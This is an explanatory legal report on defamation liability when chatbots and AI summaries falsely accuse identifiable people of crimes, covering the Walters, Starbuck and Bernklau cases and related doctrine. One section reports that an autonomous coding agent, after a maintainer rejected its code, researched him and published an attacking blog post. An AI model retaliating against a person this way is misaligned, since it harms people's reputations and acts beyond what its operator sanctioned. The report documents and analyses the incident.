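# Liability and design responses when AI systems falsely accuse identifiable people

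## What is a false accusation by an AI system, and what does defamation law require?

A chatbot or an AI search summary can falsely state, in fluent, confident prose, that a real person committed a crime or other misconduct. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north of Melbourne, Australia, learned from constituents that OpenAI's ChatGPT had falsely said he served a prison term for bribery. Hood says he has never been in prison and was the whistleblower who reported the bribery. In April 2023, he was considering suing OpenAI for defamation, as Fortune (2023) reported.

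Hood's case illustrates the subject of this report, which is false statements composed by a machine that accuse a real, identifiable person of specific wrongdoing. The subject excludes cases where someone orders a chatbot to write lies about a neighbor and then posts them, because that is ordinary defamation and raises few new questions. It also excludes accurate answers about wrongdoing. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot truthfully reporting the accusation that Richard Nixon destroyed evidence.

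The main legal remedy is a defamation suit. Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that harms that person's reputation.

### How the errors arise

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is not supported by its sources or the facts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations that contradict the model's input from those that conflict with its training data or with reality. Either kind can contain a false accusation. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges an error of the first kind in a pending suit against Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so.

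False accusations also differ in how much truth they contain. The best-known early example contained almost none. In the spring of 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One of the answers falsely stated that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University and a regular media commentator, of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. It quoted a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018.

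None of this was true. Turley writes in *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023) that he never taught at Georgetown, where the answer placed him, had never taken students on a trip of any kind in 35 years of teaching, and had never been accused of harassment. The article cited in the answer did not exist either. The Washington Post, in *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), reported finding one article from that month that mentioned him, in which he discussed a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. Volokh judged three of the five answers false, and those three cited nonexistent articles attributed to the Post, the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times.

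Reporters at the Post then asked the chatbots Volokh's question again. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing repeated the false accusation and listed among its sources a column that Turley had just published to deny it.

Invented sources make these falsehoods hard to spot. Henderson and colleagues note that models imitate the form of a real report, including quotations, so a false account of a crime reads just like a true one. An older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Lemley, one of Henderson's co-authors, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, and he and his co-authors suggest that the model turned this association into an accusation.

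The same confusion of subject matter with guilt did far more damage to Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, who had reported on criminal trials for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it handled his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the widowed, as Nieman Lab reported in *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). The crimes were real, and Bernklau's name was linked to them because he had covered the trials, but Copilot presented him as the defendant.

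Bernklau asked Copilot whether he really was a convicted father. It repeated the falsehood and called it unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family, according to a transcript of a German television report on the website of alugha, a video translation company. The false answers included his full address, telephone number and, on request, directions to his home, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. He filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person counted as the author. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned about three days later. By September 2024, Microsoft had added a prepared response that explains the error and clears him. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Bernklau's attempt at legal action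 "initially failed".

Conflation means attaching true facts about one person or company to another, often one with the same or a similar name, so it requires no invented facts. An AI summary in Bing conflated Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. It introduced the educator under his professional nickname and went on, with the word "however", to the terrorist's guilty plea and eighteen-year sentence. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, attributes the defamation entirely to that word, because it joined two accurate biographies into one false one. The educator sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023, according to another law firm, Haynes Boone.

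A fourth kind of error is a wrong identity attribution, in which the software misidentifies the person in an image. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed. A one-to-many search, which compares one face with every face in a database and returns the closest candidates, had offered his driver's license photograph as a possible match for a blurry image of the thief. The footage showed a real theft, and only the name attached to the thief was false.

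Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A reader who searches for the Post article about Turley won't find it, which is a sign that the story may be false. But looking up the crimes attributed to Bernklau or Battle turns up real trials and a real conviction, which seem to confirm the story unless the reader also checks who the defendant was.

### The elements of defamation

In the United States, defamation is mostly a matter of state law, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment's protection of speech. Written defamation is libel and spoken defamation is slander, so the chatbot cases concern libel. States count the elements differently. Delaware has five, which Judge Adams (2026) set out in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a pending suit by a conservative activist over Google chatbot outputs that he says are false. Quinn Emanuel condenses the list to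 four. Both lists require, in substance, a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, published to a third party, with fault, causing harm.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so the words must assert something that evidence could prove true or false. "He went to prison for bribery" is a statement of fact, while "He is a dreadful mayor" is an opinion, as is most obvious exaggeration. Courts ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context. Small inaccuracies do not make a statement false if its substance is true, so an article that reports a man's six-year sentence as seven years has probably not defamed him.

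The statement must be about the plaintiff, which means readers must be able to tell who is meant. A full name is usually enough, and a description can be. When two people share a name, identification depends on the surrounding details. In Battle's case those details pointed to both men, because the statement combined one man's profession with the other's conviction.

*Publication* in defamation law means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject, so a letter to one employer qualifies. The rule matters for chatbots because people often discover false statements about themselves by searching their own names. Under American law, Bernklau reading the output about himself would not have been enough to show publication, but Volokh reading the output about Turley would have been, because Volokh was a third party.

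*Fault.* The plaintiff must show that the defendant was at fault for the falsehood. The degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is.

*Harm.* The statement must injure the plaintiff's reputation, and the plaintiff usually has to prove the injury. Evidence might include a business's canceled contracts or an individual's withdrawn job offer. This evidence can be hard to get because people who avoid someone over a rumor seldom tell that person why.

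The doctrine of defamation per se, called libel per se when the words are written, eases that burden. It covers statements so plainly damaging that the plaintiff need not prove special damages, meaning specific financial losses. The categories vary by state, but an accusation of serious crime is a standard one, and many states include sexual misconduct and statements that injure people in their profession. Nearly every falsehood described above would fit. Starbuck and Keene have both framed their claims as defamation per se. Plaintiffs must still prove fault, and the Supreme Court has limited the damages that a court may presume.

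### Public figures and private persons

The law of fault rests on two Supreme Court decisions. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a jury had awarded $500,000 to a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, over a newspaper advertisement that contained several errors about the treatment of civil rights protesters. The Court overturned the award, reasoning that honest mistakes are unavoidable in public debate and that critics of government would fall silent if each mistake could cost them a fortune. A public official therefore has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures outside government.

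Actual malice depends on what the writer believed about the story's truth, not on spite toward its subject. Even a friendly writer acts with actual malice by printing a story while seriously doubting it, but carelessness alone is not enough. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil test of more likely than not.

Defendants rarely admit to such a state of mind, so plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Judge Adams lists some circumstances that courts accept: the defendant fabricated the story, the story was so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, the defendant had a motive to defame, or the defendant suspected an error and refused to acknowledge it. If the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind, and knowledge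 scattered across the organization is not enough.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the rule for private people. A magazine had falsely portrayed Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a communist with a criminal record after he represented a family suing a policeman who had killed their son. The Court held that Gertz, as a private person, did not have to prove actual malice as a public figure would. It reasoned that public figures can usually get a hearing for their reply and that most of them chose a life that invites scrutiny. States may set their own standard for private plaintiffs as long as they require some fault, and most have chosen negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

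Under *Gertz*, a private person who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury but not presumed or punitive damages, which require proof of actual malice. The Court later confined that limit to speech on matters of public concern. Quinn Emanuel expects the limit to matter a great deal in AI cases, because actual malice is so hard to prove against a company whose software wrote the words that most plaintiffs will have to document their losses.

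A limited public figure falls between a senator and a private citizen, and is public only in relation to a particular controversy or subject. Keene, whose life story became an Apple TV series, is one example. He must prove actual malice, according to Bot Mutiny. An elected mayor like Hood would face the same test if he sued under American law, and so, very likely, would Turley, who often takes part in national debates. A local court reporter in Bernklau's position could reasonably argue that he was a private person.

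### Where a lawsuit can end

Few American civil suits reach a trial. Some settle, and a contract can send others to arbitration, a private process that may produce no public ruling. A court sent Battle's claim against Microsoft to arbitration in October 2024. If a suit stays in court, a judge can end it at two points, and the rulings at those points mean quite different things.

The first is the motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the parties gather evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could amount to defamation. Delaware sets an especially low bar, requiring only that success be possible. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable.

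*Starbuck* shows how generous the test can be. To establish publication, Starbuck relied partly on an answer from Google's AI that put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he could hardly call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then trust it on this figure. A jury might well accept that objection, but Judge Adams let the allegation stand in July 2026 because the figure could conceivably be right and courts resolve doubts in the plaintiff's favor at this stage. She expressly declined to endorse the truth of anything in the complaint. Google also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling leaves that question open.

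A case that survives moves into discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. The second point is summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court makes when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that could change the result. At this stage the plaintiff needs evidence, not just allegations, for every element of the claim, and loses if any element lacks it.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a gun rights group had accused Walters of embezzlement. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. That ruling only allowed Walters to go on and try to prove his case. In May 2025, after the parties had submitted evidence, the court granted summary judgment to OpenAI.

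### What a machine-written sentence puts under strain

Falsity is the easiest element to establish. Newspapers often defend libel suits by proving the story true, but AI companies seldom can, and Google has not contended that the outputs about Starbuck are true. It is much harder to determine whether an output is a statement of *fact*. Chatbots carry notices that they make mistakes, and a reader who takes those notices seriously might treat every answer as a guess. But the answers also contain names, dates and quotations, which lead people to believe a report.

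A statement is published if even one user other than the plaintiff reads it, but this can be hard to prove for a chatbot. A newspaper prints the same words for all its readers, and courts presume that somebody read them. A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so the accusation a plaintiff sees may never have been shown to anyone else. Harm can also be hard to detect, because the person accused doesn't see the answers other users get. Volokh worried about people who look someone up before a job interview or a date, since the person they look up may never learn why they didn't hear back.

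Fault is the hardest element of defamation to apply to an AI system. Courts developed the tests of knowledge and recklessness for human speakers, and Quinn Emanuel doubts that a program predicting its next word can know that the word is false. Engineers and executives know in general that their systems make things up, but none of them has seen the specific statement about a person before it appears. Negligence doesn't require knowledge that the statement is false, but a court must still decide what reasonable care means for a product that nobody can make free of error.

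All of these elements assume that somebody made the statement. *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Tenzer, notes that many argue a claim cannot succeed because an AI system is neither a human being nor a legal entity. Tenzer thinks plaintiffs still have a chance, because people and companies create and curate the systems and other people repeat their output. The German authorities who rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint found no human author.

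## Who is the speaker when a machine makes the accusation?

Like Bernklau, an American libel plaintiff faces the problem that nobody at OpenAI or Microsoft wrote, read or approved the false sentence before it reached a user. Legal scholars disagree about how to solve this problem, and so about whom, if anyone, a falsely accused person can sue.

### The company that runs the model

Volokh, the law professor who got the false story about Turley from ChatGPT, argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that the AI company communicates the output and can be liable for it even though no human meant the words.

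One objection is that a chatbot's answer is private and differs from user to user. Volokh replies in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that libel law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the communication can be intentional or result from "a negligent act", such as leaving a defamatory note where other people will see it.

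The objection that no employee wrote the accusation is harder to answer. Volokh, in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, points out that bookstores and newsstands don't write what they sell either, but they are still liable once they know, or have reason to know, that a particular publication is defamatory. An AI company builds and can change the program that composes the falsehood, so Volokh thinks it should be at least as exposed to liability as a bookstore.

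Henderson and colleagues reach a similar result by asking who acted. A tort normally requires a voluntary act, and they expect courts to find one in the company's decision to deploy a system that answers prompts. They also note copyright cases in which courts held that the user acts when software responds automatically. An AI company could try to apply that reasoning to defamation.

The bookstore comparison shows that a company can publish words it did not write. It is weaker support for finding the company at fault, because a bookstore is usually not at fault until somebody warns it. People harmed before any warning would mostly have to prove negligence, and Volokh concedes that lay juries may then have to judge technical claims about which designs were feasible.

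### Text with no mind behind it

Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024) that a language model's output cannot defame anyone because text with no mind behind it is not a statement. He classifies the output as asemic writing, an artist's term for marks that look like writing but have no meaning.

A widely cited 2021 article by the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues similarly describes a model as stitching together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* quotes the passage.

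Burk's argument fits poorly with the reasonable-reader test. An employer who reads, falsely, that an applicant went to prison for fraud will understand the statement. Courts have also found libel where the writer did not intend to refer to the plaintiff. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper ran a comic sketch about an adulterous churchwarden named Artemus Jones, whom the writer believed he had invented. A real barrister with that name, about whom the story was false, sued and won. American law would now also require proof of fault, but the case shows that readers can take an invented story to be about a real person, whatever the writer intended.

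In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann argues that courts don't have to accept what philosophers say about machine minds, because they already treat corporations, which have no minds of their own, as capable of defamation.

Burk's view would also leave a serious gap. An invented accusation has no earlier human author, so if the output is nobody's statement, the accused person has no defamation claim until a human repeats it. Tenzer relies on such repetition to preserve some claims, but that doesn't help a job applicant if a prospective employer reads the answer and passes over the applicant without repeating the accusation.

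### The person who typed the prompt

A third view treats the user as the author and the model as a writing tool. Salib rejects this view, arguing that an AI system's answer to a question is no more the asker's speech than another person's answer would be.

A better test is how much the prompt determined the accusation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* borrows such a test from the US Copyright Office, which distinguishes tools that carry out a person's creative choices from systems whose output the person could not have predicted. The more predictably the output follows from a person's choices, the more that person is its author. Volokh's question about harassment at law schools named no professor, so under this test he was not the author of the false accusation against Turley.

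Henderson and colleagues consider four prompts about an imaginary man called Brian Lee. In the first, a user asks what the model knows about Lee, and in the second, what crimes he has committed. If the model falsely answers that he committed a robbery, they regard the first answer as a false statement of fact by the system, and probably the second too. In the third, the user requests a story about a robber named Brian Lee, which is fiction, and the user alone is responsible for passing it off as news. The fourth is the hard case, because the user requests "factual support" for the claim that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. The model may be following an instruction to invent, or it may be reinforcing a suspicion the user sincerely holds.

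The view that the user is the author makes sense when someone deliberately asks the system for a lie, but not when someone asks a sincere question, which is how most of the false accusations in the previous section arose.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School accept that AI programs have no intentions. They worry that companies could escape rules based on intention by handing work to software, so they would hold the people who design, deploy and use the programs to objective standards. A court could presume that those people intended the foreseeable results of their actions, or ask whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

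This fits a private person's claim well, because negligence is already an objective standard. It helps public figures much less, because courts can't replace the actual malice rule of *Sullivan* with a test of reasonable care.

Judges could take this approach without a new statute. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that the general rules of the common law can handle AI, and that laws written for one technology tend to become outdated and protect established companies. For false accusations, the most workable approach is probably to combine Volokh's account of publication with Ayres and Balkin's account of fault. The company publishes what its system tells a user, and the court then asks how carefully the company built and ran the system.

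### Is the output protected speech?

The answer affects the fault rules because *Sullivan* and *Gertz* both rest on the First Amendment. If a chatbot's output is not speech, the company may lose the protection of those cases, and a state might try to hold it liable without proof of fault. Burk's theory is therefore risky for an AI company to adopt, because the company would struggle to argue both that its chatbot's words have no meaning and that the Constitution protects them as speech.

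In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) believes AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the New York Times. In his view, an AI company is trying to give reliable answers, much as a publisher tries to produce reliable reporting, and readers have their own interest in receiving them. But he says AI companies can also be sued for libel, as the Times can.

AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* argues that First Amendment doctrine has never required a human to produce the expression at the moment of utterance. It cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though the player helps determine what happens on screen. Salib distinguishes chatbots from games because a game's designers have something to convey, while a chatbot's designers build it to be able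 to output almost any idea, including ones they have never considered. He still thinks that AI outputs receive some First Amendment protection.

A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, faced the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the Character.AI companion chatbots after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the product contributed to his death. The company moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she declined to rule at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech.

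*The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that Judge Conway declined to hold that Character.AI's output is speech at that stage of the case, but did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection. She also let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, treating Character.AI as a product for those claims. An unsigned analysis, *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, traces her reasoning to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett considered whether an algorithm's output reflects a human's expressive choice. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls Conway's conclusion contrary to "law and logic".

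The parties settled in January 2026, so no appellate court reviewed the order. It binds no other judge, and it did not concern defamation.

The defamation rulings haven't settled the matter either. In *Walters*, decided the same month as the *Garcia* order, the Georgia court applied ordinary libel doctrine as though the output were a publisher's speech. The *Starbuck* ruling left open whether AI output can defame at all.

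A rule that protected only human expression would also be hard to apply. Lawfare points out that protection might then depend on whether a person created, selected, edited or adopted the words. Readers can rarely tell this from ordinary text, and no existing tool can reliably distinguish human from machine writing at scale.

### One false sentence and its publishers

Suppose a model generates the false statement that Brian Lee robbed a shop. Under the republication rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is responsible for it as if they had made it first. Naming the source is no defense, so someone who writes "according to the chatbot, Lee robbed a shop" repeats the accusation. Fault is judged separately for each publisher, since one may have been careless and another not.

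The accusation originates with the model's developer, which also publishes it to the user who asked if it runs its own chatbot. Often, though, the developer sells access to another business, which uses the model on its own website. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* predicts that courts will have to decide whether the owner, the developer or the deployer is the legal publisher. They need not choose only one, since a newspaper and its reporter can both be liable for the same article. The developer controls the training and the general safeguards, while the deploying business chooses the model's task and instructions and is often better placed to notice what the system tells customers.

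A business is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its chatbot is a separate entity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, but *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) suggests that Canadian courts could extend the reasoning to defamation. A German court has likewise treated the output of a company's chatbot as the company's own statement.

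The user who asked about Lee does not publish the answer by reading it, but does by forwarding it to Lee's employer. The original publisher may also owe damages for harm caused by repetition it should have expected.

A journalist or blogger who prints the accusation reaches many more readers and is easier to sue, because they are identifiable, have an audience and had a chance to check the claim. Many states excuse newspapers that reprint a story from a reputable news agency without reason to doubt it, but that defense is unlikely to protect someone who repeats a chatbot's claim, since chatbots are known to invent things. In *Defamation by AI*, media lawyer Fuller (2026) warns of a possible "explosion of claims" against people who republish hallucinated content, even if AI companies keep winning their own cases.

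When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run it privately. The developer doesn't control these copies, so it doesn't transmit their output about Lee and can't block it after a complaint. The person running the model takes over the developer's role as publisher. The remaining claim against the developer is that it released a carelessly designed model, and that claim is weaker if someone has since retrained the model.

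On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a conversation and its answer appears for everyone to read, so a plaintiff has little trouble proving publication. Each user who quotes the falsehood in a new post may become another publisher, though Section 230 may protect that user from liability. The wider audience can also allow a claim for false light, a tort that covers misleading portrayals of a person. Volokh notes that false light, unlike libel, requires publicity to a large number of people.

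### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In all these examples, somebody asked a question. In February 2026, a coding agent (a program that carries out software tasks with little supervision) published an attack on a man after he rejected its work.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. According to his first account, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, coding agents had been sending the project so many poor contributions that the maintainers required a human who understood the changes to vouch for any new code.

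An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change that replaced one function with a faster equivalent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts. Shambaugh closed the request because he had reserved the task for human newcomers, and had spent longer writing it up for them than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.

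According to the agent's log, published as Rathbun (2026), *Two Hours of War*, the agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him, while the agent's own change had measured 36%. It wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on February 11 and linked to it from the closed request. The log lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

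The post, about 1,100 words long, attributed Shambaugh's decision to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and he says it presented "hallucinated details as truth". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. In a second account of the incident, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen supported the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

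On February 13, Ars Technica published an article on the affair containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. The reporter said that an AI tool had refused to extract passages from Shambaugh's post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, according to Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*. Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) on February 15 that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site withdrew the article and later fired the reporter, as TheWrap reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

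The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often. The operator usually answered its reports with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces one sentence of the operator's statement as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing.

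The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down", but also told it not to be an asshole. The file invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that an operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence, set out in a third post, is a record of 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. That record makes a human impostor unlikely, but it can't rule out a private message from the operator. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of the reactions too credulous.

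### Who would have been liable?

Calling someone insecure or a hypocrite is usually opinion, so most of the post would not support a libel suit. Even if it had falsely stated that Shambaugh took money to reject other people's code, he could not sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

The operator would be the natural defendant. If the operator ordered or approved the post, or wrote it while posing as an AI, the case would be ordinary libel. If the agent acted alone, Shambaugh could argue that the operator negligently published the post by giving a program a public blog and telling it to respond without asking. The comparison with a carelessly abandoned note is imperfect, because someone who leaves a note normally knows what is in it.

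Shambaugh would probably count as a private person and need to prove only negligence, since a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by attacking him. The operator would reply that nobody could have foreseen the attack from such a mild file. That was a fair point in February 2026, but it is weaker for anyone setting up a similar agent now. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the agent publish unsupervised. It would matter little whether the human or the program wrote the line about not standing down.

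The operator's conduct afterward could be a separate basis for liability. Volokh cites cases holding property owners liable for defamatory material that others post on their premises, once the owners know of it. In one, *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California tavern left a defamatory message about a woman on its washroom wall after her husband complained. Rathbun's operator heard about the angry reaction, told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

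A claim against a model developer would be much harder. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so Shambaugh would first have to find out which model wrote the sentence. The developer could then blame the operator's configuration. Henderson and colleagues think that argument gets stronger the more a third party has altered or manipulated the system. Here the operator used a short file in plain English and none of the elaborate tricks people use to defeat safeguards, so a court might expect the developer's precautions to have worked. The makers of OpenClaw supplied general-purpose software and are further removed from the accusation. GitHub, which hosted the blog, would invoke Section 230.

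Ars Technica would have been the simplest party to sue if its invented quotations had damaged Shambaugh's reputation. It published them under its own name, and its editor admitted that doing so broke the site's written policy.

The operator has remained anonymous, and the AI Incident Database lists both the agent's deployer and its language model as unknown. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners. Without such rules, a plaintiff in his position would have to start by asking a court to order GitHub to hand over its account records.

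## Does a warning that the AI may be wrong defeat the claim?

Even if an AI company counts as the publisher of a false accusation, it can argue that it told readers not to trust the answer. OpenAI made that argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* and won. The law firm Haynes Boone calls the ruling the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI.

### What the journalist asked and what he saw

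Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs and calls himself the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun rights news site, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint and asked ChatGPT for a summary.

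OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one party's account of the conversation, citing the chat log. Riehl first pasted passages from the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, pasted only the link and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using.

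Riehl entered the link again without any other text. This time ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document and falsely described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, it answered yes and falsely named Walters as the embezzler. It then produced a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, supposedly accused Walters of taking its money and falsifying records to hide the theft. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

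Riehl had seen several warnings by then. OpenAI's terms of use, which he had accepted in January and again that day when he bought a subscription, told users to check the accuracy of the output. A line under the text box said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He also knew from experience that it sometimes gave what he called "flat-out fictional" answers.

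Riehl searched online for the accusations and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Then he called Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened". Checking took about an hour and a half, and he never published the accusation. When he challenged ChatGPT about it, the reply was that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint". The next day Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

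The parties disagree about what Riehl believed during those ninety minutes. OpenAI says he saw at once that the answer was wrong, because he knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes other parts of Riehl's testimony. Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He asked his business partner what to do, and the partner thought the accusation could be true. Riehl also testified that he did not believe the message about internet access, because ChatGPT later claimed so convincingly to have read the document.

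### The three grounds for the ruling

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted summary judgment to OpenAI on three independent grounds.

The first concerned whether the words could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", which is the test under Georgia law. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. She relied on the disclaimers, the message that ChatGPT could not open the link, and the knowledge cutoff. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI had testified that the output contained "contradictions and other red flags". Cason separately found that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

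The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Georgia law measures negligence by what a reasonable publisher with ordinary professional skill would have done, and Walters offered no evidence of what that required or how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert gave uncontradicted testimony that the company had made great efforts to reduce hallucinations. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, since OpenAI knew it would produce falsehoods. Cason answered that this argument would impose strict liability, meaning OpenAI would be liable however much care it took.

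She also held that Walters was a limited public figure on gun rights and had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT invented one. To show actual malice, he argued that OpenAI's constant warnings proved it knew it was circulating falsehoods. But according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Cason required evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew this particular output was probably false, and there was none.

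The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him, and OpenAI produced text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" his lawsuit had brought. An accusation of embezzlement is normally defamation per se, but Cason held that his admission rebutted any presumption of harm. Presumed damages also required actual malice, because she considered the subject a matter of public concern. Georgia allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff first asks for a correction, and Walters had not. He argued that asking would have been pointless, since OpenAI could hardly retract an answer from a finished conversation.

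Any of the three would have been enough to end the case. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason as writing of the first, "This alone is sufficient to require summary judgment".

The three grounds are not equally hard for future plaintiffs to overcome, though. Someone who has lost a job or a contract can overcome the ruling on damages. On fault, a better-prepared private plaintiff could hire an expert to testify about OpenAI's precautions. The ruling on meaning is harder to overcome because most chatbots carry a similar notice.

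### How far the disclaimer argument reaches

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought Walters should never have brought the case. On the first ground, however, he wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough to negate liability, this whole kind of litigation is moot.

Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* suggests that defendants can credibly argue that no reasonable recipient would take AI-generated content as a statement of fact. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI as suggesting that its outputs can never really be factual because they are "probabilistic". This argument is too broad because it would apply equally to an accurate answer about a company's address, and people ask chatbots for an address because they expect to learn it.

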